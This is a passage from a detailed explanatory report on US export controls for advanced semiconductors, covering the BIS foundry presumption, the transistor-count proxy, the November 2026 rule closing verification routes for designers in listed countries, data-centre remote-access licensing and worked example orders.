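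It also pointed out that a foundry needed the OSAT's attestation before it shipped the wafers, when the final package did not yet exist. The OSAT could only attest to the package it planned to build. The association thought this made an accurate attestation impossible, and asked BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved OSATs.

Other requests concerned details that could matter a great deal to a particular chip:

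- Designs contain "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but help to keep the surface even during manufacturing. The association wanted BIS to say that they do not count. The rule's method for close cases includes both "active and passive" transistors, which might cover them.
- Several customers often share one wafer to make prototypes, usually a few hundred dies of each design. The association wanted an exemption for these wafers, or at least for up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer.
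- An approved OSAT may own a packaging plant in China. The foundry route excludes packaging in D:5, but the OSAT route has no such condition. The association asked BIS to confirm that the parent company's attestation would be enough.

When BIS amended the note in April 2026, it changed only the deadline for designers.

### Why use transistors as a proxy?

A foundry cannot easily measure a chip's computing power, but it knows its own process and can work out the transistor count with the packager's help. BIS called these "verifiable technical metrics". A powerful AI chip needs many transistors for its arithmetic circuits, so a low count is evidence that a chip is not one.

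BIS had already used a transistor count since October 2023, when it made an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM a red flag. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds, so a foundry with an order for, say, a 45-billion-transistor chip had no guidance on whether to believe the customer.

Three generations of Nvidia data-centre chips show how the 30-billion-transistor limit relates to the manufacturing process. The A100 has 54.2 billion transistors by Nvidia's count. The densities and the last column follow from the transistor counts and die areas.

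| Chip | TSMC process | Transistors (billions) | Die area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Area needed for 30 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16 nm | 15.3 | 610 | 25.1 | 1,196 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 25.9 | 1,159 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 54.2 | 826 | 65.6 | 457 |

Chip-printing machines normally expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A die of that size would have about 21.5 billion transistors at the P100's density and 22.2 billion at the V100's. The quick estimate would be higher, since it uses the highest density the process allows, but it would reach 30 billion only if that density were at least 35 million per square millimetre, 35 per cent above the V100's. A single die made on TSMC's 16 nm process is therefore almost certain to pass. At 7 nm, a die a little over half the size of the A100 reaches 30 billion transistors.

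A 16 nm chip can exceed the limit if its package contains more than one large die. For example, two V100 dies together have 42.2 billion transistors.

#### Testing the proxy on the V100

The V100 has a TPP of 2,000, so it would fall under 3A090.a only if its performance density were at least 5.92. Its performance density is 2.45, which is also too low for 3A090.b, the entry for mid-range data-centre chips, which requires at least 3.2 at this TPP.

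The V100 has 21.1 billion transistors, so it also passes the transistor-count test, even though its package contains HBM. The P100 passes both tests easily, and the A100 fails both.

The two tests give different results for a package with two V100 dies. Its TPP is 4,000 and its performance density is still 2.45, so it falls under 3A090.b, not 3A090.a. But because it has 42.2 billion transistors, the foundry would have to presume that it was a 3A090.a chip. The foundry would also have to presume this of an ordinary processor with more than 30 billion transistors and little capacity for AI, unless its designer was approved or authorized.

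### How a design could stay below the count

Some chips that BIS wants to control can also fall below the transistor limit. A chip that was exactly half an A100 would have 27.1 billion transistors, a die area of 413 square millimetres and a TPP of 2,496. Its performance density would be the same as the A100's, 6.04, so it would be a 3A090.a chip. But because it would have fewer than 30 billion transistors, an attestation from a foundry or approved OSAT would overcome the presumption.

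Overcoming the presumption removes the foundry's duty to assume that the chip is controlled, but the chip keeps its classification and would still be controlled. The foundry would need a licence to ship it to China if it knew the chip's real performance, and otherwise would again depend on the customer's figures.

A lower limit would catch more of these chips. At the A100's density and performance per transistor, a chip reaches 3A090.a with about 17 billion transistors. A limit of 17 billion would also catch the V100, which is not controlled, and more of the large processors in ordinary products. BIS said a chip below its limits was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of foundry chips in general, since most are for other uses, but it is less reassuring when a customer has designed a chip to fit under the limit.

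A designer could also split a large chip into several small ones. BIS described one version of this, in which a customer orders a die with a transistor count just below the level that raises a red flag, then pays an OSAT to build it into a package above the performance thresholds. This is why the count under the rule includes all the advanced logic dies in the final package and must come from the foundry or an approved OSAT. Two half-A100 dies in one package would fail because they have 54.2 billion transistors in total.

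However, the count covers only what is inside a single package. If the designer puts each half in its own package, both pass, and the buyer can mount them on the same circuit board. With smaller pieces, the designer does not even have to misstate their performance. A quarter of an A100 has 13.6 billion transistors and a TPP of 1,248, which is below every threshold in 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Four of them have the arithmetic performance of a whole A100. They would work together less well, because connections across a circuit board are slower and use more energy than those inside a chip, and the buyer would have to pay for four packages. A company that cannot buy A100s might still find this worthwhile.

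Both packaging routes were also open to designers of any nationality, so a Chinese company could use them without a front company. A front company in a third country could use them without the checks that applied to authorized designers. Chip companies in South Korea used the approved-OSAT route as a "fast track" for orders from designers in third countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are located, as Morrison Foerster explains.

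## Why was the rule tightened in November 2026, and what else is in it?

BIS says it changed the foundry presumption to gain "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories in third countries, as Chinese designers use TSMC's in Taiwan. BIS also had a legal problem to clear up, because companies and lawmakers had been unsure for 18 months how much of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule was still in force. They were unsure because the presumption relied on licence requirements that BIS had rewritten in the AI Diffusion Rule and then stopped enforcing.

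### How the AI Diffusion Rule created the doubt

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. It also put a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training), and added licence exceptions for destinations that did not worry the US government. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and would replace it.

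The licence requirement based on a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent dates from 17 November 2023. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), in January 2025 BIS moved this requirement for 3A090.a chips into the paragraph that contained the new worldwide licence, but left it where it was for the weaker 3A090.b chips. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence, it was unclear whether the older requirement still applied to 3A090.a chips. On the most permissive reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy an A100 without a licence but still needed one for a slower chip.

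This doubt also applied to the foundry presumption, which has no effect where a 3A090.a chip needs no licence. Shipments to Shenzhen clearly needed one. But if a Singapore subsidiary of the imaginary Shenzhen company had placed the order and taken delivery in Singapore, TSMC could have argued that it needed no licence, even for a chip it had to presume was controlled.

BIS tried once before November to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. On 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its published agenda, the government had promised "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad.

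The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, then raised a different objection. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before the rule can take effect. On 12 May, the GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. The GAO replied that a blanket order not to enforce was a final decision with real effects on companies. It also noted that the AI Diffusion Rule would remain legally in effect until Commerce formally rescinded it.

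Law firms interpreted this differently. Pillsbury (2026) stressed that no legally valid action had exempted anyone from complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. Baker McKenzie (2026) thought the decision did not change the position of companies that were following the older rules. These views are compatible, because an exporter had little reason to expect a penalty from BIS but was relying on a press release rather than a legal exemption.

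### The guidance and the lawmakers' letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the question about Chinese subsidiaries on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In response to questions, it confirmed that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for the ".a" chips. That requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy covered only shipments to companies without a Chinese or other D:5 parent. BIS allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to go on using chips they already had "until further notice". On 17 June, it confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also applied to computers and other products containing such chips.

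It is less certain why BIS acted on a Sunday. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had begun to circulate in Washington two days earlier. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials spent the following week arguing over whether their own policy had opened the gap. This account is second-hand and not careful, since the article also quotes a sentence that does not appear in the guidance. BIS said publicly that the requirement had never lapsed. Trade lawyers broadly agreed that the guidance was a clarification and not a new restriction, according to *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

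The guidance may still have made the rule stricter for exporters than it was in 2023. The original requirement applied only if an exporter had "knowledge" that a chip was going to a company with a D:5 or Macau parent. The guidance instead relies on the paragraph from the AI Diffusion Rule, which has no such condition. Hogan Lovells concludes that an exporter can now break the rule without knowing who owns its customer. Baker McKenzie describes this as a return to the 2023 control, but BIS cites the newer paragraph explicitly, so the stricter reading fits the text better. The difference matters to a foundry that has unknowingly taken an order from a front company. Baker McKenzie adds that BIS has never settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, which matters for joint ventures.

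In the guidance, BIS confirmed that a controlled chip needed a licence if it was going to a Chinese subsidiary abroad. It did not mention foundries or confirm that they still had to presume that an advanced logic chip was controlled.

On 8 June, senators from both parties urged the administration to adopt stricter rules to stop TSMC and other foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to *美跨黨派議員促川普政府，阻中國海外子公司向台積電下單 AI 晶片*, from the Taiwanese news site TechNews (2026).

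Representative John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, made a more modest request on 6 August. In a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, by then the head of BIS, he asked the bureau to clarify that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule remained in effect, as the House Select Committee on China explained when it published the letter. Alper, who covered the letter for Reuters, attributed the uncertainty to the administration's decision not to enforce another rule to which the foundry rule referred. (Her story also applies Moolenaar's phrase "a critical step" to the foundry rule. In the House Select Committee on China's text of the letter, he uses it for the May guidance.)

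### Who wrote the November rule, and when?

In a press release dated Sunday 15 November 2026, BIS wrote that it had released the rule that day. Law firms give the date as 16 November, when BIS filed the rule for public inspection. The rule's docket number begins with 261116, which fits the later date. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. The 60-day comment period would end on 18 January 2027, but that is a federal holiday, so the deadline is 19 January.

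The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and security policy. This is unusual because the rule bears BIS's name and, as the GAO notes, Congress directed the president to use his export control powers primarily through the Commerce Department. BIS did not explain why other parts of the government had written the rule. It may have wanted to show that the White House supported the rule, or to distance itself from the contents.

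Officials justified the rule on national security grounds. In the text, BIS warns that foreign companies could use American computing power to train AI models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Officials did not link the rule's timing to domestic politics. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster wrote that it came amid worldwide attention to chip smuggling and "predictions of intense congressional oversight" of the administration's approach, but that is not evidence of a political motive.

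Moolenaar welcomed the rule on 16 November, saying in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". But the administration had loosened its own policy ten months earlier, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) dropped the presumption of denial for licences to export some chips to China and Macau.

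The lawmakers' letters probably had some influence on the foundry provisions, because the change goes beyond the clarification Moolenaar had requested and towards the tighter limits the senators wanted. It is hard to say how much, though. BIS does not credit the letters in its summary of the rule, neither Moolenaar's statement nor the press release mentions foundries, and early headlines were about access to AI chips, as in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

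### A licence for renting out computing power

The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where other documents use "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote that it is following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Only the wording has changed. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but an "SI semiconductor" in the rule is an ordinary AI chip, such as the A100 of 2020. The older term remains in the name "AI Diffusion Rule".

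The largest part of the rule concerns data centres. Under the May guidance, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy controlled chips, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data-centre company because BIS did not count remote use as an export. BIS had reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Liu reported that Chinese technology companies had turned to data centres in Southeast Asia to train their AI models.

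BIS now requires a licence to send AI chips or servers to a data centre, wherever it is, if the exporter knows that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. The summary in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the restriction as one on sales to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. BIS will judge applications case by case.

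"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the limit is equivalent to about 2,400 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,404

A data centre needs fewer chips to reach the limit if the chips are faster. About 570 would be enough at a TPP of 21,000, the ceiling in the January 2026 rule on sales to China. TPP measures speed, so the figure itself is the same whether the chips are rented for a week or a year.

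BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as a single system. Suppose a Malaysian company has two data centres and lets a Beijing company use 1,500 A100s in each. Each site provides a TPP of about 7.5 million, which is below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is about 15 million, and the chip supplier needs a licence. The Beijing company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers.

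The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later begins to provide that much computing power to Chinese customers, its owner or operator must obtain a licence. A foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content usually falls outside the EAR, but Morrison Foerster explains that exporters cannot use this *de minimis* allowance here.

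BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which it considers less of a threat. These include the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. However, the same chips can train either a recommender system or a language model, so a data centre that relies on the exception will need some way to know what its customer is running.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable". Operators can reasonably reply that they relied on BIS's own published opinions.

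### Five more countries

BIS singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for their risk of diversion. The licence requirement for AI chips going there applies no matter who rents the computing power. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Commerce has also threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

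A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States does not need the country licence if the exporter reports the shipment to BIS. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian or Japanese competitor would need. This exclusion covers only the country requirement, so the American company's supplier still needs a licence under the other provision if the company plans to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers from that data centre.

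The list of countries also helps to determine which chip designers lose routes for overcoming the foundry presumption.

### The formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and 4E091, the control-list entry for AI model weights. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule and the licence exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, so Morrison Foerster writes that BIS removed "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule.

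BIS states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". This is true of the worldwide licence, but since May 2026 BIS had been basing its requirement for Chinese-owned companies on a paragraph that the rule had rewritten. Now that BIS has rescinded the rule, companies no longer have to work out which parts of it BIS intends to apply. Moolenaar also has his answer that BIS intends to enforce the foundry rule, since it would otherwise have had no reason to amend the presumption.

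## What must a contract chipmaker do now, and what is new about it?

A foundry now needs a licence to send a Chinese company any logic chip that the company designed and the foundry made at 16/14 nm or below, however weak the chip is. Until 18 November 2026, the foundry could usually avoid this requirement if it packaged the chip itself outside China and the total transistor count was below 30 billion. The November 2026 rule took that option away for designers in China and many other countries. The 16/14 nm line and the presumption that goes with it are almost two years older than that rule.

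### Which routes closed, and for whom?

이 of ETNews gives the most exact account of the change. Under paragraph (a) of the BIS note, a foundry relies on performance figures from an approved or authorized designer. Under (b), the foundry counts the transistors itself, and under (c), an approved outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) counts them. BIS has closed (b) and (c) to any designer located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and to any designer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Macau is covered because it belongs to D:1, though the article does not list it separately.

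Other accounts are less specific. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes in its summary that the rule reduced "the number of pathways" for designers located in destinations where AI chips need a licence. These are the same countries, though that passage does not mention parent companies. Morrison Foerster confirms that the parent's headquarters counts as well as the designer's location. The Reuters story in The Straits Times covers only Chinese customers and only the foundry's own check.

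These accounts are compatible, with one possible exception. Morrison Foerster writes that the "affected routes depend on the designer's location or its ultimate parent's headquarters", which could mean that BIS closed both routes to some designers and only one to others. More likely, it means that both location and ownership decide who is affected. ETNews describes a single list of countries with the same two routes closed to all of them, and BIS also refers to a single set of destinations.

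| Designer | Can its own figures clear the chip? | Can a transistor count clear the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Located in D:5 or Macau, or with its ultimate parent there | No, because it cannot become approved or authorized | No longer |
| Located in the rest of D:1 or D:4 or in the five added countries, or with its ultimate parent there | Only if it is approved or authorized | No longer |
| Anywhere else | Only if it is approved or authorized | Yes |

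The same two routes close for every group, but the effect is much harsher for Chinese companies. A Chinese designer has no route left because it cannot apply for a place on the approved list. A Malaysian designer with no Chinese owner can apply, and if BIS accepts it, it can use its data sheets to clear its chips.

Israel, which is in D:4 and has many chip designers, may be a special case. When BIS first required licences for AI chips going to D:1, D:4 and D:5 in October 2023, it excluded countries also in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, which include some US partners. Israel is in A:6. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as restoring the earlier requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5. If BIS also restored the exclusion, Israel is not a destination that needs a licence, and designers there should still be able to use a transistor count. ETNews does not mention an exclusion.

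BIS could have closed the two routes only to Chinese-owned designers. 이 explains the wider list as a response to a scheme in which Chinese investors set up a company in South-East Asia, split an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit, and order the pieces from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan. An ownership test would catch this only if the foundry discovered who the investors were, whereas a location test requires the foundry to know only where the designer is. But the location test also catches designers in Malaysia or Brazil that have nothing to do with China. According to ETNews, the main users of the closed routes were small and medium-sized designers without approved status.

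The location test does little to stop a front company in Taiwan, Japan or Germany, because those places are not on the list. A designer there can even qualify as authorized if it conceals its Chinese parent. For these orders, the foundry still depends on finding out who really owns the customer.

### What is older than November 2026?

Since January 2025, TSMC has had to presume that affected Chinese customers' advanced chips fall under US controls. It could overcome that presumption by checking the designs, but it can no longer do so for these customers. Some reports make the presumption itself sound new. The Straits Times, for example, says that TSMC can no longer check the designs and that the chips are "instead presumed" to fall under US controls. ETNews gives the correct sequence, and so does Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial press that describes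 a further restriction on companies that had still been using TSMC and Samsung.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had presented the January 2025 rule partly as a way to help foundries and OSATs comply, writing that members of the public had asked for more due diligence procedures. The transistor count was the most useful part of that help for anyone making ordinary chips for Chinese customers.

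The following table compares the three main rules as they affect a foundry outside China.

| | October 2022 | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers control | The chip's processing power and interconnect speed. (The 16/14 nm line applied only to goods for factories in China.) | A process at 16/14 nm or below, or non-planar transistors. The foundry must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a data-centre chip. | The same |
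| Who vouches for the chip | Usually the customer | An approved or authorized designer, the foundry or an approved OSAT | An approved or authorized designer. The foundry or an approved OSAT can still vouch for chips from designers outside the listed countries. |
| When the foundry needs a licence | When it ships a chip above the limits to China | When nobody can vouch for the chip. This applied worldwide on paper, but BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide part in May 2025. | When nobody can vouch for the chip and it is going to D:1, D:4, D:5 or the five added countries, or to a company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |

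#### The designer matters more than the buyer

The rule does not ban selling 16/14 nm chips, or even much more advanced ones, to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes the condition for the first route as a test of the company that designed the chip. This is more accurate than JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, which describes the route as covering exports *to* an approved or authorized designer and so suggests that the recipient's status matters.

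MediaTek of Taiwan is an approved designer and sells phone processors made on TSMC's latest processes. TSMC can ship a MediaTek processor straight to a phone factory in Shenzhen without a licence if MediaTek's data sheet puts it below the 3A090.a thresholds and the factory's owner is not on a restricted list. But if the factory's owner designs a slower processor and orders it from TSMC at 16 nm, TSMC needs a licence.

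This gives Chinese companies a reason to have someone else design their chips. A Shenzhen company could write the specification and pay a design firm in Taiwan to turn it into a circuit. The Taiwanese firm's data sheet could clear the chip if that firm is authorized and counts as the designer, but no data sheet can clear it if BIS regards the Shenzhen company as the designer. A foundry that takes such an order without asking who did what takes a considerable risk, since Sophgo was also a customer acting as an intermediary between TSMC and the company that ended up with the chips.

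#### Could BIS have spared small chips?

BIS could have narrowed the rule by adopting the Semiconductor Industry Association's proposal to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. Combined with the November changes, this exemption would have kept most Chinese television and phone chips made at 16 nm free of licence requirements. A chip with a quarter of an A100's transistors would not have qualified for the exemption.

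An exemption at 10 billion transistors would have left a gap, because a designer could have used smaller pieces. An eighth of an A100, for example, has about 6.8 billion transistors and a total processing performance (TPP) of 624, so it would pass. Exploiting the gap would be expensive, since a buyer would need eight packages to match the processing performance of one A100. BIS avoided the gap by closing the routes entirely, but it also took on the licensing of a great many chips that nobody would use to train a large AI model. Companies that want the exemption can ask for it again in their comments on the rule.

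### One order, step by step

A foundry that receives an order now has to work through roughly the following steps.

1. It checks the process. If the order is for a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, or one with non-planar transistors, the presumption applies. For any other chip, the foundry uses the ordinary rules for classifying goods.
2. It identifies the designer and looks for it on the approved list. If the company is not there, the foundry checks whether it qualifies as authorized, which brings the customer form and the quarterly reports to BIS. An approved or authorized designer can overcome the presumption with a data sheet that puts the chip below the 3A090.a thresholds.
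3. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry establishes where it is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If either is in one of the listed places, the presumption stands and no transistor count can change that.
4. For the remaining designers, the foundry looks at the packaging. It can count the transistors if it packages the chip itself outside D:5 and Macau, or it can obtain a count from an approved OSAT. The presumption falls if the total is below the limit for that year.
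5. If the presumption still stands, the foundry treats the chip as a 3A090.a chip and looks at where it is going and who will receive it. This includes the packaging plant, since wafers sent to a plant in Malaysia are an export to Malaysia.
6. If the destination or the recipient requires a licence, the foundry looks for an exception. If there is none, it waits for a licence before shipping.

The foundry must also act on what it already knows. If its engineers have seen enough of a design to realise that the data sheet is false, the foundry cannot use it. The Entity List applies whatever the result of these steps.

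The third and fifth steps use different tests. The third applies to the designer and covers all the listed countries, while in the fifth the recipient's parent company matters only if it is in D:5 or Macau. Suppose a Malaysian designer with no Chinese owner and no approved status orders a 12 nm chip from TSMC. The presumption stands because of the designer's location. TSMC needs a licence to send the chips to the designer's office in Penang but not to its office in Tokyo, because Japan is not on the list and the company has no parent in D:5. If the designer belonged to a group in Beijing, TSMC would need a licence for Tokyo too.

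### How far up does the foundry have to look?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now expects foreign foundries to check their customers thoroughly, including whether persons in D:5 or Macau own any part of them or control them, directly or through other companies. BIS's summary of the rule ties this duty to the new control on data centres, but it names foreign foundries explicitly, and a foundry would need the same information anyway to identify a designer's ultimate parent.

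The check is broader than the legal test. It covers any stake at all, while the test depends on where the company at the top of the chain has its headquarters. A few hypothetical cases show the difference.

A designer in Singapore may be owned directly by a holding company registered in the Cayman Islands and indirectly, through that company, by a group run from Shenzhen. The designer cannot overcome the presumption, because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. This would be true even if the group's top company were registered in the Cayman Islands, as Alibaba's is, because the rule refers to a company's headquarters and not its place of registration.

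In another case, a Chinese state fund owns 15 per cent of a German designer, and German investors own the rest. The foundry's check should find the fund. But a minority shareholder is not normally a parent company, so the stake alone should not close the transistor routes or make a licence necessary. The case is harder if the fund can appoint most of the directors or veto important decisions, since BIS refers to "control" as well as ownership. The foundry would then have to read the shareholders' agreement, which the designer may not want to show it.

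In a third case, the founder and sole owner of a Singapore chip designer is a Chinese citizen who has lived in Singapore for years. BIS refers to persons *in* D:5 or Macau, which suggests that residence matters rather than nationality. The company would still lose the transistor routes because of its location.

BIS's description of the duty also mentions only D:5 and Macau, but designers with parent companies in D:1, D:4 or the five added countries can't use the transistor routes either. A foundry that looked only for Chinese owners could therefore miss a parent in Brazil and wrongly accept a transistor count. This would usually not matter for a chip going to Europe or Japan, where a Brazilian-owned company needs no licence, but it would matter for a chip going to Brazil.

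These checks are separate from a BIS rule on ownership. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and some other lists to businesses that they own by half or more. It suspended this Affiliates Rule less than two months later. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, ten days before the foundry change took effect, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to 10 January 2027. For now, a foundry must find out whether a designer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, but half-ownership by a listed company does not automatically subject the designer to Entity List restrictions. If BIS lets the suspension lapse in January, the foundry will also have to check whether listed companies own half or more of the designer.

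### Would BIS grant a licence?

BIS says it will review applications under the new data-centre control case by case. It makes no such commitment for foundry orders in its summary of the rule, so the same policy may not apply to them.

The policy of January 2026, under which BIS reviews some AI chips for China case by case, does not suit ordinary chips. A phone processor is far below the policy's TPP ceiling of 21,000, but BIS wrote the policy with American AI chips in mind and tied the volume a maker can ship to China to the maker's US shipments. If BIS applied that condition literally, a Chinese designer that sells nothing in the United States would have a cap of zero, and even its weakest chip would fall under the older presumption of denial.

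BIS probably does not intend to treat a television chip more strictly than one of Nvidia's AI processors. It could be generous with applications for chips that are obviously not meant for AI. An application can include the transistor count, die area and data sheet, which are good evidence of a chip's purpose. A BIS official now judges that evidence instead of the foundry, but an official who sees a TPP of 40 should quickly recognize that the chip is not meant for AI.

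Even so, a designer cannot plan a product around that hope. A chip made on one of these processes takes a long time to design, and the designer has to pay for much of the work before the foundry makes any wafers. A designer that will learn only at the end whether it may receive the chips has a strong reason to choose another process or foundry, even if BIS later approves nearly every application. The speed of BIS's decisions may matter as much as its approval rate.

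### Exceptions and goods in transit

Few of the exceptions help a Chinese designer. One, Notified Advanced Computing, lets exporters send some controlled chips to China after notifying BIS. According to ArentFox Schiff, it can cover chips above the 3A090.a thresholds if they are not designed or marketed for data centres. A foundry cannot use it for a phone chip that is still under the presumption, because the presumption also treats the chip as a data-centre chip. As a result, the exception might cover a gaming processor with a TPP above 4,800 but not a phone processor with a hundredth of that performance that comes straight from the foundry.

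The manufacturing exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, is more useful to companies outside China. An authorized Japanese designer with a true 3A090.a chip may be able to use it to have TSMC's wafers packaged in Malaysia without a licence. The packaging would otherwise need one because Malaysia is now one of the five added countries. Chinese-owned companies are not eligible for the exception.

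American-owned companies also have an advantage in the five added countries. Suppose a designer in Singapore belongs to a US group but is neither approved nor authorized. Because the designer is in Singapore, a transistor count cannot clear its chips. But shipments to it in Singapore do not need the new country licence if the exporter reports them to BIS, so the presumption adds little more than paperwork there. A Singaporean competitor would need a licence for an identical chip.

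Morrison Foerster describes a conditional grace period of 30 days for goods that had already left when the rule took effect. Counted from 19 November, it ends on 19 December 2026. BIS usually writes such clauses for goods already aboard a ship, plane or truck under a firm order. A pallet of packaged chips on its way from Taoyuan airport to Shenzhen on 19 November would be a typical example.

The clause helps a foundry much less than it helps a company that sells from stock. An advanced wafer can spend three months in the factory, so most of the chips on order on 19 November were still in production rather than in transit. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on the rules on the day it ships. A wafer that TSMC started in September, when a transistor count would have cleared it, needs a licence if TSMC ships it to a Chinese designer in December.

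The rule restricts shipping but not manufacturing, so a foundry could finish the wafers and keep them in its own warehouse while the designer waits for a licence. But chips made to one customer's design are worthless to anyone else, and if BIS refuses the licence, the foundry and the customer will have to argue over who pays. It is therefore sensible to stop work early, as TSMC did. Morrison Foerster advises chip designers, foundries and OSATs to review their contracts as well as their customer checks.

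### Four example orders

#### A Chinese phone-chip designer at 16 nm

A company in Shanghai designs a processor for cheap phones and orders it from TSMC at 16 nm. The die measures 80 square millimetres. Its AI circuits perform 5 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to the company's data sheet.

The chip has about 2 billion transistors, at about 25 million per square millimetre. Its TPP is 5 × 8 = 40, and its performance density is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. Even the lower of the two 3A090.a thresholds requires a TPP of 1,600, 40 times the chip's.

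On 18 November, TSMC could have packaged the chip in Taiwan, attested that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors and shipped it to Shanghai. From 19 November, TSMC had to presume that the same chip was a data-centre processor. The designer cannot be approved or authorized because it is in D:5, and TSMC may no longer rely on the transistor count. TSMC therefore cannot ship the chip without the licence required for sending 3A090.a chips to China.

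A company headquartered in a Country Group D:5 country cannot avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery in Taiwan, because BIS also requires a licence to transfer its chips within a country. For the same reason, TSMC probably needs a licence to send the wafers to ASE for packaging elsewhere in Taiwan.

#### Its Singapore subsidiary

The Shanghai company then has its subsidiary in Singapore place the order. The subsidiary employs its own engineers and has designed the chip itself.

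This does not help, because the subsidiary is in one of the five added countries and its ultimate parent is in D:5. Either fact rules out a transistor count, and the parent's location also prevents the subsidiary from becoming approved or authorized. If TSMC ships the chips to Singapore, it needs a licence because of both the country and the parent. If it ships them to the subsidiary's warehouse in Rotterdam, it still needs a licence, but only because of the parent.

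The treatment of this order has changed more than that of the first, because TSMC has lost two ways to justify shipping it. Before 19 November, TSMC could have cleared the chip with a transistor count, regardless of who owned the subsidiary. Even if the count had been too high, TSMC could have cited the doubts about the AI Diffusion Rule to argue for shipping to Singapore, at least until BIS issued its guidance in May 2026.

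Moving the design team to Munich would take the subsidiary out of the listed locations, and selling it to a German investor would remove the Chinese parent. The subsidiary would need both changes to rely on the transistor count again. TSMC would then have good reason to ask whether the sale was real, especially if the chips still went into the Shanghai company's phones.

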